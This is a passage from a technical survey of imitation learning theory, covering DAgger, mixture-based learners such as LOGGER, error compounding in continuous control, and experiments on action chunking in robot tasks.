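The algorithm takes a weighted vote among improper predictors and finds the points where less than about 1/(2K) of the weight dissents. If some member of H agrees with the vote at all these points, the algorithm uses that member. Whenever that member makes a mistake, at least about 1/(2K) of the weight was also wrong, and the algorithm reduces the weight of the predictors that erred. If H has no such member, some K of the vote's labels at these points cannot all be right. The algorithm then splits each predictor into K copies, each of which assumes that a different one of these labels is wrong, and reduces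 the weight of any copy whose predictor voted for the label it assumes is wrong. This reduces the total weight without the algorithm making a mistake.

The small majority votes mentioned earlier make only on the order of L mistakes, and drawing a member at random also removes the dependence on K. For the case where no member is perfect, Hanneke, Livni and Moran give a learner that draws one member of H in each round and has expected regret of order √(LT log(T/L)).

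The class of singletons on the natural numbers shows why random draws help. An adversary can make a deterministic proper learner err in every round. But a learner that draws its singleton uniformly from the first million numbers errs on any question labeled 0 with probability at most one in a million. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 0.01 mistakes on average before seeing a label of 1, which identifies the target.

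The proof for general classes uses the minimax theorem, which can fail when players have infinitely many options. For example, if two players each name a number and the larger one wins, a player who knows the other's random strategy can win with probability as close to 1 as desired. Hanneke, Livni and Moran show that the theorem holds for every yes-or-no game that doesn't contain an infinite version of this game, which a finite Littlestone dimension rules out.

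### Learners that a computer can run

These results allow the learner to use a strategy that no computer program could carry out. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, require a strategy that a program can carry out, for rules on the natural numbers. Their learner must make only finitely many mistakes, but the number need not be bounded in advance.

After each round, the adversary's answers must fit some member of the class, but that member may change. With the class of singletons, the adversary can therefore answer 0 forever. For this reason, Kalociński and Steifer use a looser definition of "proper". It allows any predictor that, for each finite set of inputs, agrees with some member of the class on that set, so "always 0" counts as proper for singletons.

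If a program can list the rules in the class one by one, a simple learner can go through the list and predict with the first rule that fits the data. It makes finitely many mistakes if the list contains every rule that the adversary could imitate. An improper learner can use a list that also contains other rules, but a computable proper learner exists only if some program can list exactly the rules that the adversary could imitate. Kalociński and Steifer construct a class for which a program can produce a longer list of this kind but not the exact one. Computable learners can therefore learn this class, but none of them is proper, even under the looser definition.

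### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Imitation becomes an online problem when the learner can consult the expert during training. From here on, H is the horizon again. Because a cloned policy can drift into states that the recordings don't cover, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches. They called the method DAgger, for "dataset aggregation":

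1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy, and ask the expert which action is right in each state it visits.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the policy that performs best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A cloned driver kept falling off no matter how many laps the human expert recorded, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the driver stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so the recordings had no examples of getting over an obstacle from right next to it.

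The analysis treats each round of DAgger as a round of online learning. In round n, the learner plays a policy π_n, and the loss F_n(π) of any policy π is the rate at which π disagrees with the expert in the states that π_n visits. The loss depends on π_n because a policy's execution error depends on what it does in the states it reaches itself. F_n(π_n) measures how often π_n disagrees with the expert in those states, and other policies are compared with it on the same states.

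The guarantee also depends on how costly mistakes are. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let μ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner plays N policies and returns one of them at random, its expected execution error is at most

μH × (average loss of the best fixed policy + regret/N)

For example, suppose H is 100 and μ is 5. If the average loss of the best fixed policy and the regret per round are each 0.5%, the bound is 5. The earlier bound for cloning, which has a factor of H², is 50 when the error rate on the expert's states is 0.5%.

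The bound is useful only if the regret grows more slowly than N. DAgger chooses the policy that did best on all the data so far. Ross and colleagues prove that its regret is small if the loss is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, for example squared error with a suitable penalty on large weights. A count of disagreements doesn't have this property, and policies such as decision trees may have no natural parameters in which any loss is convex.

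### A fork in the road

Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, proved that without convexity, a proper learner may be unable to keep its regret small. For every horizon of 3 or more, there is a problem in which every learner that plays policies from the benchmark class (the policies it has to compete with) has regret proportional to N, even if it chooses them at random.

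In their example, a car reaches a fork, turns left or right, and stays on the road it has taken. The expert turns left at the fork, steers right on the left-hand road, and steers left on the right-hand road. The benchmark class contains only "always left" and "always right". The expert is outside this class because its action depends on the state.

With a horizon of 3, an episode consists of the fork and two steps on one of the roads. If the learner plays "always left", it agrees with the expert at the fork and disagrees at the next two steps, so its loss is 2/3. If it plays "always right", it disagrees at all three steps, so its loss is 1. The learner's total loss over N rounds is therefore at least 2N/3.

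In every state, the expert goes either left or right, so exactly one of the two constant policies disagrees with it. Their losses add up to 1 in each round, and the better one has a total loss of at most N/2. The learner's regret is therefore at least 2N/3 − N/2 = N/6. For a general horizon, the learner's loss is at least N(H−1)/H, so its regret is at least

N(H−1)/H − N/2 = N(H−2)/(2H)

which approaches N/2 as the horizon grows. For H = 3, the bound of N/6 is slightly too low. The best a proper learner can do is to play "always left" in three quarters of the rounds, which gives it a regret of N/4.

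Drawing a policy at random helps in Cover's problem because the adversary has to fix the answer before the draw. But in imitation, the drawn policy determines which states the learner visits. A learner that draws "always left" or "always right" ends up on the road where that direction is wrong.

A proper learner can have large regret and still perform as well as the best member of the class when both drive. Suppose a wrong action adds a loss of 1 on either road and 0 at the fork. Both constant policies then have a loss of 2 per episode, so any proper learner matches the best member. But its large regret makes the general guarantee useless, and an improper policy can do better than either member.

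### Drawing a policy at every step

Li and Zhang remedy this with a mixture that redraws a member of the class at every step. With equal weights, the car takes each road half the time and then steers the wrong way half the time, so the expected cost falls from 2 to 1.

Drawing one policy per episode does not have this effect. The car still takes each road half the time, but if it drew "always left", it keeps steering left on the left-hand road, and the cost is still 2. Both methods visit the same states equally often and differ only in whether the choice of road determines how the car steers afterwards.

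Drawing a policy at every step also makes the loss linear in the weights. Given the states that the learner visited, the loss of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' losses:

F_n(mixture) = sum over members π of (weight of π) × F_n(π)

The formula gives the true loss of the mixture the learner just played because each draw is independent of how the car reached its current state. With one draw per episode, the formula can give the wrong loss. The table shows the losses for a horizon of 3.

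| What the learner plays | Its own expected loss | Loss of "always left" on the same states | Loss of "always right" on the same states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One draw per episode, left with probability 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A new draw at every step, left with probability 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the third row, the weighted average of the members' losses is 1/2, but the learner's true loss is 3/4. Li and Zhang used the same environment to point out that a 2017 analysis by Wen Sun and colleagues was flawed because it applied the formula to policies drawn once per episode. In the last row, the learner has no regret.

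The learner now chooses a list of weights in each round, and it can do so without randomness. Hedge's guarantee for linear losses holds even against an adversary who sees the weights before setting the losses, so it also holds when the states depend on the weights. With B policies in the benchmark class, the regret is of order √(N ln B), apart from a factor of μ and the error in estimating losses from a sample of states. Li and Zhang call this framework LOGGER.

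### Fewer questions for the expert, more computation

Hedge has to keep a separate weight for every policy, which is impractical for a large class. Li and Zhang therefore assume the learner can call a search routine that returns the best member of the class for any list of examples. A standard method for online learning adds some randomly labeled examples to the data and plays the policy the routine returns. This fails in imitation because the learner again plays a single member of the class.

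The algorithm LOGGER-M requires a small set of states on which any two policies in the class disagree at least once. It assigns random labels to these states, runs the search many times with different labels, and plays an equal mixture of the results. Its regret is of order √N.

A second algorithm, LOGGER-ME, has regret that doesn't grow with N. A small change in the weights changes the visited states, and therefore the losses, only slightly, so in each round the learner makes a trial run to estimate the coming losses before it chooses its weights. LOGGER-ME needs more expert labels per round but fewer rounds.

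The next table compares these algorithms with a version of behavior cloning that minimizes the number of disagreements. The table uses H = 100, μ = 5 and a target of 1 for the part of the execution error that comes from limited data. The numbers leave out constants, logarithms, and factors such as the number of actions.

| | LOGGER-M | LOGGER-ME | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of interaction | 250,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
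| Expert labels | 250,000 | 250,000 | 100 million |
| Searches of the class | 6 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^11 | 1 |
| Multiplier on the best member's disagreement | μH = 500 | μH = 500 | H² = 10,000 |

The number of labels falls by a factor of H²/μ², so consulting the expert helps most when single mistakes are easy to correct. This saving requires a huge number of searches. The label counts are upper bounds, so cloning may need far fewer labels than its bound.

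The bounds in the last row use different measures of disagreement. For cloning, disagreement is measured on the expert's states, while for the LOGGER algorithms it is the worst case over states that mixtures might visit, which can be higher. At the fork, the best constant policy disagrees with the expert on 1/3 of the expert's states but on up to 1/2 of the states that a mixture visits. The multipliers matter more in this example, where μ is 1 and H is 3, so the bound is 3 for cloning and 1.5 for the mixture. Cloning chooses "always right", which agrees with the expert on the left-hand road but never takes that road, and has a cost of 2. The mixture with weight 3/4 on "always left" has a cost of 1.25.

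### A different benchmark in every round

Regret compares the learner with one fixed policy over all rounds. Dynamic regret is stricter because it compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round's states. A learner with low dynamic regret would have a better guarantee, since no single policy would have to do well on the states from every round.

Achieving low dynamic regret means finding weights for which no member of the class does better than the mixture on the states the mixture visits. At the fork, a weight of 3/4 on "always left" has this property. For larger classes, Li and Zhang show that finding such weights can be as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain much by switching alone. They build an environment in which any mixture with low dynamic regret encodes near-optimal strategies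 for both players.

Finding such an equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in the class PPAD, and researchers believe these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. If they are right, no polynomial-time learner that plays these mixtures can guarantee dynamic regret growing more slowly than N. The theorem does not cover improper learners that play other kinds of policies.

### Ensembles that collect better data

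LOGGER-M requires the benchmark class to have a small set of states that tells all its policies apart, and only a few classes, such as certain linear ones, are known to have one. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, replace this condition with one on the environment. The learner must be able to sample states from a covering distribution, which gives every state at least σ times the probability that any mixture gives it. In each round, the new algorithm trains several policies, each on all the data so far plus a random number of states drawn from the covering distribution and labeled at random. It then plays an equal mixture of these policies. The algorithm works for any finite class, and its regret is again of order √N. The number of expert labels it needs grows in proportion to 1/√σ, so it needs ten times as many when σ is 0.01 as when σ is 1.

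Low regret does not guarantee the best possible mixture. Regret is measured against the best fixed policy on the states the learner visited, so the benchmark changes from run to run. At the fork, the mixture with weight 3/4 on "always left" has no regret but disagrees with the expert 50% of the time. A weight of 5/8 would reduce the disagreement to about 48%, although that mixture has some regret. Li and Zhang leave open how to overcome this limitation.

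They also tested Bootstrap-DAgger, a simpler method that applies bagging to the data collected so far and doesn't need a covering distribution. On four simulated walking and running tasks, an ensemble of five policies learned faster than DAgger and behavior cloning in almost every case. The exception was one task in which the class could represent the expert, where DAgger did about as well. The ensemble took about twice as long to run as DAgger.

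In further tests on two of the tasks, a single policy trained on the data that the ensemble had collected did about as well as the ensemble, while an ensemble trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger. The improvement therefore came from using the improper policy to choose which states to ask the expert about, and the final policy could be an ordinary member of the class. These tests do not directly check the theory of mixtures, because the actions were continuous and the final ensemble averaged its members' actions instead of drawing one member at every step.

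## Continuous control: imitating a smooth expert with a smooth policy

With discrete actions, an imitator can often choose exactly the action the expert would, and its error need not grow with the horizon. A steering angle or a motor torque can take any value in a range, so an imitator almost never reproduces it exactly. Small errors lead the imitator to different states from the expert's, and its response can increase the deviation. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some systems the deviation grows exponentially with the horizon H for every imitator in the expert class, although some policies outside that class avoid this growth.

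### Small errors in a stable system

In a continuous control system, states and actions are lists of numbers, and a fixed function gives the next state from the current state and action. The learner does not know this function, but it sees n recordings of a deterministic expert. The learner's error on the expert's states is the root-mean-square distance between its actions and the expert's in those states, summed over the H steps. Its execution error here is how much its cost exceeds the expert's.

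Errors naturally grow in an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on its end. To exclude that explanation, Simchowitz and colleagues require exponential stability. Suppose the system runs twice, from starting states a distance D apart and with actions that may differ. For some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1, the distance between the two runs after t steps must be at most

Cρ^t · D + C · (sum over steps k of ρ^(t−k) × difference between the actions at step k)

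With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, an action error of 0.01 moves the next state by at most 0.01, and 22 steps later its effect is below 0.001. The condition must hold both when the system follows a fixed list of actions (open loop) and when the expert chooses the actions (closed loop).

A proper imitator here must be deterministic, smooth and Markovian (its action depends only on the current state), like the experts. The theorem covers a larger class, which Simchowitz and colleagues call simple policies. These may add random noise, such as Gaussian noise of a fixed size, if the noise has the same distribution in every state. The average action must still be smooth, with a limit L on how fast it changes with the state and a limit M on how fast its slope changes. Both limits may be looser than the expert's.

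For any whole numbers s ≥ 2 and k ≥ 1, let ε_n = n^(−s/k). Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of stable systems and experts in which some proper learner has an error on the expert's states of at most order ε_n. But for every learner that returns simple policies, some member of the family gives it an expected execution error of at least order

min(1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²))

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The second term caps this growth, and the cap is lower for policies that can change more sharply.

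The bound does not depend on how the learner uses the recordings, so it also covers methods that infer the expert's goals or are given the cost function. Longer recordings do not help. The large error occurs with at least a fixed probability, so the bound does not come from rare, extreme errors.

### Two experts that destabilize each other's systems

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. In this version, the state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, u and v.

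| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.25x + 0.375y + u | −0.9375x + 0.375y + u |
| Next y | −0.375x + 0.5y + v | 0.5y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.25x − 0.375y | 0.9375x − 0.375y |
| Expert's v | 0.375x | 0 |

Both systems are stable if the actions are always zero. In system 1, a positive x would grow by 25% a step on its own, but it also lowers y, and the lower y pulls x back. Each expert sets x to 0 in one step in its own system, but in the other expert's system it multiplies the size of x by 2.1875 at every step.

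Half of the recordings start with x = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.375y and v = 0, which keeps x at 0 and halves y at each step. A learner therefore cannot tell from these recordings which system produced them.

The other half start in a separate region, where the expert's first action is a complicated smooth function of the state. The correct action takes the system exactly to x = 0 and y = 0. The learner estimates the function from examples, so it misses by about ε_n and arrives with a small nonzero x. No recording shows how to correct this error.

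Near zero, a smooth policy that copies the experts on the recorded states is approximately u = ax − 0.375y for some number a. The second term cancels the effect of y on x, which also removes the pull that kept system 1 stable. The policy therefore multiplies x by a + 1.25 at each step in system 1 and by a − 0.9375 in system 2. These factors differ by 2.1875, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.09375 or more. Even with the best choice, a = −0.15625, an error in x grows by more than 9% per step, or by a factor of about 7,800 over 100 steps if it stays in the region where the formulas apply.

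State-independent noise doesn't change this. If two runs receive the same noise, the difference between them grows just as it would without noise. A policy that always chooses zero would be stable in both systems, but would differ from the expert by 0.375y on the recorded states, and more data would not reduce that error. A learner that knew the system could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilize it, although the search might be slow.

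### Why held-out recordings miss the problem

Unlike in the earlier examples, an improper learner has no advantage here over a proper one in predicting on fresh data from the training distribution. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the lowest worst-case error on the expert's states is exactly the same for proper learners as for learners that may return anything.

This is because the functions the expert may use in the separate region form a convex class, and the distribution of starting states is fixed. Replacing an estimate with the nearest member of a convex class never increases its root-mean-square distance from the true function. Restricting the learner to the expert class therefore adds no error until the policy acts.

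Engineers often set some recordings aside and measure how well the policy predicts the expert's actions in them. In the two-system example, x is 0 in all the recorded states near the origin, so the score there does not depend on a. The values a = −1.25 and a = 0.9375 score equally well, but each works perfectly in one system and fails badly in the other. A larger test set would only measure the same quantity more precisely.

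Simchowitz and colleagues observed this in a simulation of system 1 with four coordinates and slightly slower growth. They trained a neural network by behavior cloning on 8,192 recordings. As training continued, its validation loss fell while its cost over 32 steps of acting rose.

### Leaving the expert class

An imitator can avoid the growth by alternating between the two experts' rules. Suppose x is 0.001 in system 2. The first expert's rule changes it to about −0.0022, and the second expert's rule then sets it to 0. In system 1, the first expert's rule sets x to 0 immediately. The two rules agree whenever x is 0, so alternating adds no error on the recorded states. The policy is improper because its action depends on the time as well as the state. A policy with memory could instead identify the system from the first two states and use the right rule from then on.

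A third option is to draw one of the two rules at random at every step, like the per-step mixture that helped at the fork in the road. The right rule removes the error, and the wrong one multiplies it by 2.1875, so the probability that any error remains after t steps is 2^(−t). If each step's cost is |x|, capped at 1, and the initial error is 0.001, the expected cost at any step never exceeds about 0.002. Drawing one rule for the whole episode would fail half the time. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of randomness because the two possible actions differ in proportion to the error, which makes the noise depend on the state.

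Randomizing the policy helps only partly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, including most mixtures, the error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly than ε_n as data is added. This result uses the root-mean-square cost, which gives extra weight to rare large errors.

A deterministic Markovian policy can also succeed if it is not smooth. It can divide the sizes of x into bands that get narrower toward zero, and alternate between the two rules from one band to the next. If the rule for one band is wrong, x grows into the next band, where the other rule sets it to 0. With suitable bands, the error never grows by more than a factor of about 4.8. But the policy has to switch rules infinitely often as x approaches 0.

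### Acting in chunks

Robot engineers commonly use action chunking, in which a policy plans several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. Such a policy is not Markovian, because most of its actions depend on an earlier state.

Chunking can help by letting a stable system run without feedback for a while. Suppose an imitator has a = 0, so it copies the recorded actions and ignores x. If it acts one step at a time in system 1, it cancels the effect of y on x at every step, and x grows by 25% a step. With chunking, it plans all the actions in a chunk from the value of y at the start of the chunk. An error in x still changes y during the chunk, but the planned actions don't cancel that change, so y can reduce the error.

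| Actions per chunk | An error in x after 32 steps in system 1, as a multiple of its initial size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 |
| 4 | 41 |
| 8 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 0.86 |

In system 2, the error shrinks to 13% of its initial size regardless of chunk length. A better-chosen policy can use shorter chunks, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that chunks of three actions are enough to keep the execution error near ε_n in their construction.

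They also compared several kinds of policy in their simulation, measuring the largest drift in a direction where the expert stays at zero. Ordinary behavior cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates each action by gradually refining random noise, did better even when it predicted one action at a time. Diffusion policies that predicted chunks of 4 and 8 actions did better still, and their errors did not grow exponentially. Purely random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy.

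Engineers usually adopt diffusion policies because a human expert may do a task in several ways. Here the expert had only one way, so the benefit must come from something else. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because the diffusion policies also used a different network and learning rate than the cloned policy.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a general guarantee for chunking in open-loop stable systems. If the chunks are long enough, the squared distance between the imitator's trajectory and the expert's is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, for any horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of constants such as C, divided by log(1/ρ). The guarantee assumes the planned actions come from a policy that would be stable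 in some simulated system, which need not resemble the real one.

The policy must execute the chunks it predicts, because a policy that plans many actions and executes only the first is still subject to the original lower bound. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions the policy predicted mattered much less. In that task, a low-level controller moves the arm to each requested position, which makes the system open-loop stable. On a simulated running robot without this property, chunking made performance much worse.

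### Unstable systems and more varied recordings

If the system is unstable without the expert's steering, no choice of output class is enough in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct such systems in which every learner has an execution error of at least order

min(2^H · ε_n, 1)

even if its policy is random, abrupt or dependent on the whole history. Over 20 steps, 2^H is already about a million. The construction moves the system to a new region at each step, where an unknown rotation enlarges any deviation, so what the policy learns at one step is no help at the next. The theorem needs enough coordinates to hide these rotations, at least 43 for a horizon of 100. In an unstable system with a single coordinate and an unknown sign, alternating between rules still works.

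Better recordings can remove the difficulty without an improper policy. In the two-system example, a learner could tell from one recording with x = 0.01 whether the expert chooses −1.25x or 0.9375x. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread out enough, with a probability density that changes gradually, the execution error of ordinary behavior cloning with a smooth policy grows only in proportion to H. Their result requires the expert to stabilize the system, which may be unstable on its own.

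An expert who performs a task well may rarely visit such varied states. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the expert's actions as they are carried out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off course, and the recordings show how the expert corrects it. The noise also disturbs the system most in directions where errors grow quickly, so the learner gets the most information about the errors it most needs to correct.

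They recommend disturbing only some of the recordings. A learner that sees only disturbed recordings may never learn exactly what the expert does on the normal path, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove. With half of the recordings disturbed by noise of size σ, the squared trajectory error is at most of order H/σ² times the squared error on the combined recordings. This holds for smooth systems and policies if σ is not too large.

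In tests on simulated running and walking robots, this method performed about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data in one round, without observing the learned policy. When the noise was large, the method failed badly if the data recorded the noisy actions instead of the intended ones.

### Tests on robot tasks

Later experiments suggest that stability is only part of the reason chunking works in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. They also tested a policy that picks a random delay at each step. The table gives success rates on some of their simulated tasks.

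| Tasks | One action from the current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (average of 90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Chunking makes the policy observe and decide less often, but a delayed policy decides at every step and still did better on Libero-90, so fewer decisions cannot explain the whole gain. Lazzati and colleagues argue that older observations are useful because the imitator had had less time to drift from the states in its recordings when those observations were made.

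They support this with bounds for systems that do not enlarge errors by themselves but may not shrink them either. A Markovian imitator's error can grow by a factor of order 2^H. Chunks or delays of k steps reduce this factor to order (k+1)^(H/k) if the policy accurately predicts the expert k steps ahead. For H = 100, the factor is about 10^30 for the Markovian imitator, 3 × 10^10 for k = 10 and 2,600 for k = 50.

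Human experts can also fall outside the class of Markovian policies. In one task, people paused for several steps after reaching a drawer handle and then pulled. The state barely changed during the pause, so a policy based only on the current state cannot determine when to start pulling, but a chunked or delayed policy can. However, chunking did not generally help most in the tasks where the demonstrators depended most on the past.

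On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an ensemble-like effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations. A random delay uses all of these predictions, and it performed nearly as well as chunking.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested directly whether errors shrink during a chunk. In twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal slightly changed one action, replayed the following actions unchanged and measured the resulting error in the robot's movement. Over 24 steps, the error clearly fell by at least half in no more than 5.5% of sampled states in any task. It clearly doubled in 3% to 31% of sampled states and showed no clear change of that size in the rest. Over the first 8 steps, it doubled in 40% to 85%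 of states, so most of the growth came early and then leveled off.

Under exponential stability, the error can grow at first, because C can be larger than 1, but it must eventually shrink. Goyal mostly saw the error level off, so Zhang and colleagues' guarantee may not explain why chunking succeeds on these tasks. Choosing a new action at every step rarely made the error shrink either. The task-specific policies had learned from expert recordings that contained no deliberate disturbances, and Goyal recommends training on disturbed states so that policies learn to recover.
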